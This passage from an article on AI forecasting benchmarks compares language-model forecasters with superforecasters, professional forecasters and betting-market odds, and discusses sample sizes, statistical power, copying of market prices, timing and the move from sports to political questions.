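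The models have probably caught up since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the top system was Cassi AI's, which was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show that the systems differ from the superforecasters in accuracy, or that they are equal.

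The superforecasters last forecast in 2024, and the AI systems now answer newer questions. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on each market question from the forecaster's. The pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) calculated the resulting margins in *The Copier Line*. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions.

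The superforecasters' margin has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.002 to 0.035, which is much wider than the 0.005 gap between them and Cassi. The interval will stay about as wide however many questions Cassi answers, because it comes from a fixed set of 57 human forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that nobody can collect human forecasts for a benchmark after the fact. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

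Good Judgment has pressed this objection hardest, and it has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. Its *Not So Fast* compares the superforecasters to runners who left the track two years ago. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the company normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, twice the benchmark's average, and that the benchmark's participants did not work in teams. The complaint about teams seems overstated, given the discussion stage. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human mark by luck.

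Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids a frozen human baseline by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, on a scale where zero is a tie. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

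AI forecasters passed the easier human baselines first. Lu (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* and found that they forecast better than the human crowd but much worse than a group of experts. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest.

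Prophet Arena uses prediction market prices as its human baseline instead of recruiting forecasters. Its questions are about events that trade on these markets, in fields that include politics, economics, entertainment and science. The market price is free, always up to date and available for every question. Its quality depends on how many informed people trade on the event, which is usually far more for a presidential election than for an obscure film award.

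Dominus's analysis suggests that market prices are hard to beat outside sport too. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

### How many matches a comparison needs

The World Cup results give enough information to work out how large a test must be. Suppose two forecasters predict the same matches. Let *d* be the true gap between their average scores and *s* the standard deviation, from match to match, of the difference between their scores. The number of matches needed is about

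*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*²/*d*².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

The 95% confidence interval that Schröder and colleagues give for the effect of web access runs from 0.0044 to 0.0403. Half the width of the interval is 0.018. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.0092, and multiplying by the square root of 104 matches gives *s* = 0.093. To detect a gap of 0.002, which is about how far the best chatbots trailed the market in Ding and colleagues' test, a researcher would need

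(2.80 × 0.093/0.002)² ≈ 17,000 matches.

That is 16 seasons of the Spanish, English and German top divisions combined, or more than 160 World Cups.

The calculation assumes that matches are independent, that the spread stays the same in other competitions, and that the researcher chose one comparison in advance. The spread comes from comparing the same models with and without web access, averaged over seven models. A single model's differences would be noisier.

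Comparing two forecasters takes fewer matches when their forecasts nearly agree. The interval for Gemini's lead over the closing odds, −0.006 to 0.008, implies that the difference between their scores had a spread of only 0.036 from match to match.

| True gap in three-way Brier score | Matches needed, spread 0.093 | Matches needed, spread 0.036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 690 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 2,700 | 420 |
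| 0.002 | 17,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.001 | 68,000 | 10,000 |

Testing on 5,000 matches would shrink the uncertainty in Gemini's result to 0.001, but would give only a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.001. An 80% chance would take 10,000 matches.

These numbers are manageable because both forecasters predict the same matches. The closing odds' score varied by about 0.4 from match to match. If the forecasters predicted different matches, that variation would not cancel out, and detecting a gap of 0.002 would take more than 600,000 matches per forecaster.

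A claim of parity needs a different test, because a small sample can easily miss a real gap. The researcher should state beforehand how large a gap would matter, then collect enough forecasts for the whole confidence interval to fall within that distance of zero. For Gemini and the odds, 104 matches are enough to rule out a gap of 0.01 in either direction but not one of 0.005.

### Keeping the comparison fair

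A model with web access can copy the odds. Good Judgment quotes ForecastBench's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect, according to Epoch AI. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price typically made their forecasts less accurate.

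A contest should include an entry that copies the betting odds, and credit a system only with what it adds to them. Researchers can also mix the odds with the model's forecasts, choose the weights on past games, and check whether the mix beats the odds alone on new ones. Removing the odds from the prompt is not enough if the model can search for them. The same checks should apply to human forecasts, because ForecastBench's superforecasters also saw market prices, and some cited them in their explanations.

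People who choose to enter a contest, like the Monash tipsters, differ from people in general, and top-heavy prizes tempt them to exaggerate their forecasts. Paid panelists tend to be less motivated. ForecastBench's public participants had about three minutes a question and little incentive to do well, so beating them shows less than beating keen amateurs. Researchers can recruit a panel before the season, require a forecast on every game, and pay according to a proper score instead of rank. They should also report what tools the panel used, since a person using a rating model is a different baseline from a person without one.

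Forecasters can improve their average Brier score by skipping questions, even if they know nothing extra. Suppose two forecasters know the true probabilities for 200 games, half of them even and half with a 90% favorite. The one who forecasts every game expects a Brier score of 0.17, while the one who skips the even games expects 0.09.

Filling in missing forecasts also causes problems, as it did for ProbabilityFootball's crowd average. Under ForecastBench's original rules, a system that skipped a market question was assigned the market's own forecast, which most entries could not match. By August 2026, according to Dominus, the benchmark was filling gaps with 50% and excluding systems that answered fewer than 95% of the questions. Researchers should fix the list of games in advance and compare each pair of forecasters only on games that both forecast. A system could still skip difficult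 games, so researchers should also publish its score on the full list, with a naive forecast in each gap.

Later forecasts usually have an advantage. Across 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, the market price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, while the price in the prompt, which was ten days older, scored 0.0843. That difference of 0.0076 is larger than the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters, and a system that copied the price in its prompt would appear to lose to the market. At the World Cup, models with web access improved by 0.0054 between the start of each stage and the day before a match. Each forecast therefore needs a time stamp and should be compared with the market price at that time.

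Timing is a bigger problem in tests on events that have already happened, because search results can reveal the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes one such test on 177 Metaculus questions. The system scored 0.0934 against the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after recalibration of its probabilities. Its raw score was 0.0999. The researchers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, which might also have improved, since crowd averages are often too cautious.

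### From sport to politics and technology

Much of this applies to other subjects. The algebra of averaging and the case for proper scores hold for any yes-or-no event. The order of the baselines also seems similar, at least in the middle of the ranking. On ForecastBench, the combined forecast of eight experts beat that of 49 amateurs, and on Metaculus the models passed the crowd before they caught the professionals. Schröder and colleagues argue that forecasting soccer requires a model to find current information, weigh conflicting reports and quantify the remaining uncertainty. Forecasting a ceasefire requires the same skills. Researchers can also use sports to test within a month whether web access helps, then check the result on questions that take longer to resolve.

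One argument against using sports contests as the baseline is that sports forecasters have far more precedents to work from. Thousands of past matches show how often a strong home team wins, but there are few comparable precedents for a new kind of weapon or a treaty on AI. It is also harder to test forecasters on politics, because nobody can collect 17,000 independent elections. Political questions are rarely independent, since one national polling error can make forecasts of dozens of races wrong at once, so two hundred of them may provide less evidence of a forecaster's skill than a hundred soccer matches.

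Thin markets are the other problem. *Predictability in Major League Sports* suggests that the odds in the four American leagues are so accurate partly because people bet so much money on them, and that smaller markets may not correct their mistakes as quickly. Schröder and colleagues likewise warn that closing odds have no direct equivalent in other fields. ForecastBench offers some evidence for this, as its superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on 57 questions even though the market's price was ten days newer than the one they had seen. A panel of people would be very unlikely to beat the closing odds on major sports by that much.

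Good Judgment argues that people will keep their advantage on questions with little data and fast-changing circumstances, the kind its clients ask about. That is plausible, but the summer's near-tie on Metaculus is some evidence against it, because not all of the questions there are about neat data series. Most questions that have resolved so far had short horizons, so there is little evidence about how well people or machines forecast several years ahead.

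The methods of comparison used in sports seem safe to apply to other subjects, but the rankings need fresh tests. A model that matches the closing odds partly by reading them may have no source as good when it forecasts a coup. Conversely, one that trails the odds on soccer might still forecast better than a market with a dozen traders. A benchmark on politics or technology should include recruited experts as well as the market price, since either could be the harder baseline to beat.
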